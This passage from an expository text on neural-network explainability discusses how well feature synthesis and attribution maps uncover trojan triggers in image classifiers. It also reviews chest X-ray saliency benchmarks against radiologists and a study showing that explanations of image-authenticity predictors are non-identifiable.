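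The search can still fail, however. If it starts at z = 1, the slope with respect to z is zero, so nothing pushes the search towards the sticker until some other change raises z above 5. Ordinary evidence for the class may also raise the logit more easily than the trigger does, and then the image just shows the class. Regularizers or a generative model may rule out the trigger because it looks unnatural. Even if the trigger appears in the image, someone has to recognize that the strange shape is a trigger.

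In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier to compare attribution methods with feature synthesis methods. The triggers were small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, or natural objects in the scene. Sixteen attribution methods often failed to identify the triggers, even when the researchers supplied images that contained them. The researchers then asked people to identify the triggers from images made by seven existing synthesis methods, including forms of feature visualization. People recognized some triggers, but no method revealed all of them.

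The choice of tool therefore depends on whether the cue behind the fault appears in the user's photographs. If it does, an attribution map can show whether it matters to a particular prediction. A synthetic image of a wolf surrounded by snow would suggest that the network associates wolves with snow, but not that snow determined the prediction for the husky. If a trigger appears in none of the photographs, only a search beyond them could find it. An attribution map would miss it, as would showing people the photographs that most activate a unit, even though that method worked well in the experiments with GoogLeNet.

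### Comparisons with radiologists

Medical imaging offers an unusually good reference because radiologists can mark where a disease is visible. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar summarize two sets of results for chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located ten kinds of finding significantly less accurately than radiologists did, and was worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. Several gradient methods did no better than chance, and their maps changed substantially when researchers trained the same kind of network again.

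Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven but had difficulty with small findings, as one would expect from a map that starts as a coarse grid. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues examined maps for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They tested how well the maps localized abnormalities, whether they depended on the network's weights, and whether they stayed similar after retraining.

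A map may agree poorly with a radiologist for two reasons, which these studies can't fully separate. The map may misrepresent a network that uses the right part of the image, or it may correctly show that the network uses something else, such as a tube inserted to treat the disease. Both are failures for a doctor who wants help finding the disease, but the second would be a valuable discovery for a developer who wants to know why the network reached its answer.

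### Similar predictions, different explanations

Retraining raises the wider question of whether a network's behaviour determines its explanation. Suppose two pixels have the same value in every available image. The networks f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ then give identical outputs on all the data, but a correct map of f highlights the first pixel and a correct map of g highlights the second. Testing on that data could not show which network uses the evidence that people use.

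In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) looked for this problem in networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used six pretrained networks, including a ResNet, a DenseNet and two VGGs, and 1,367 images rated by 25 people. They left the pretrained layers unchanged and trained a small head on each network to predict the average rating. The correlation between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. They made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that masks squares of three sizes.

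Retraining the head ten times, with different random starts and training images, changed the Grad-CAM maps very little. The average correlation between maps of the same image was 0.99 for four of the six networks, and 0.78 for the lowest. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the layers that produce the feature maps never changed. In the chest X-ray studies, by contrast, retraining could alter the whole network.

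Maps from different networks agreed much less. The average correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and generally low for LIME. For the occlusion maps they were close to zero, except between the two VGGs, where the correlation was 0.35. Some images produced similar maps in all six networks, but others produced completely different ones.

Part of the disagreement between the maps reflects a real difference between the networks. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity from image quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, the VGGs' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four networks kept a correlation of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGGs had apparently learned to predict quality, so it makes sense that their maps look different.

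The weak agreement shows that a network's success at predicting people's judgements is poor evidence that its heatmap marks what people looked at. The maps may still be faithful, since each could be correct for its own network. The study is also limited because the networks predict a rating instead of a class, their predictions are only moderately accurate, and LIME's linear functions fitted them only moderately well.

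Averaging the predictions of 60 trained models, ten for each network, raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73. Masking can explain this combined prediction too, but a single map took several hours to compute.
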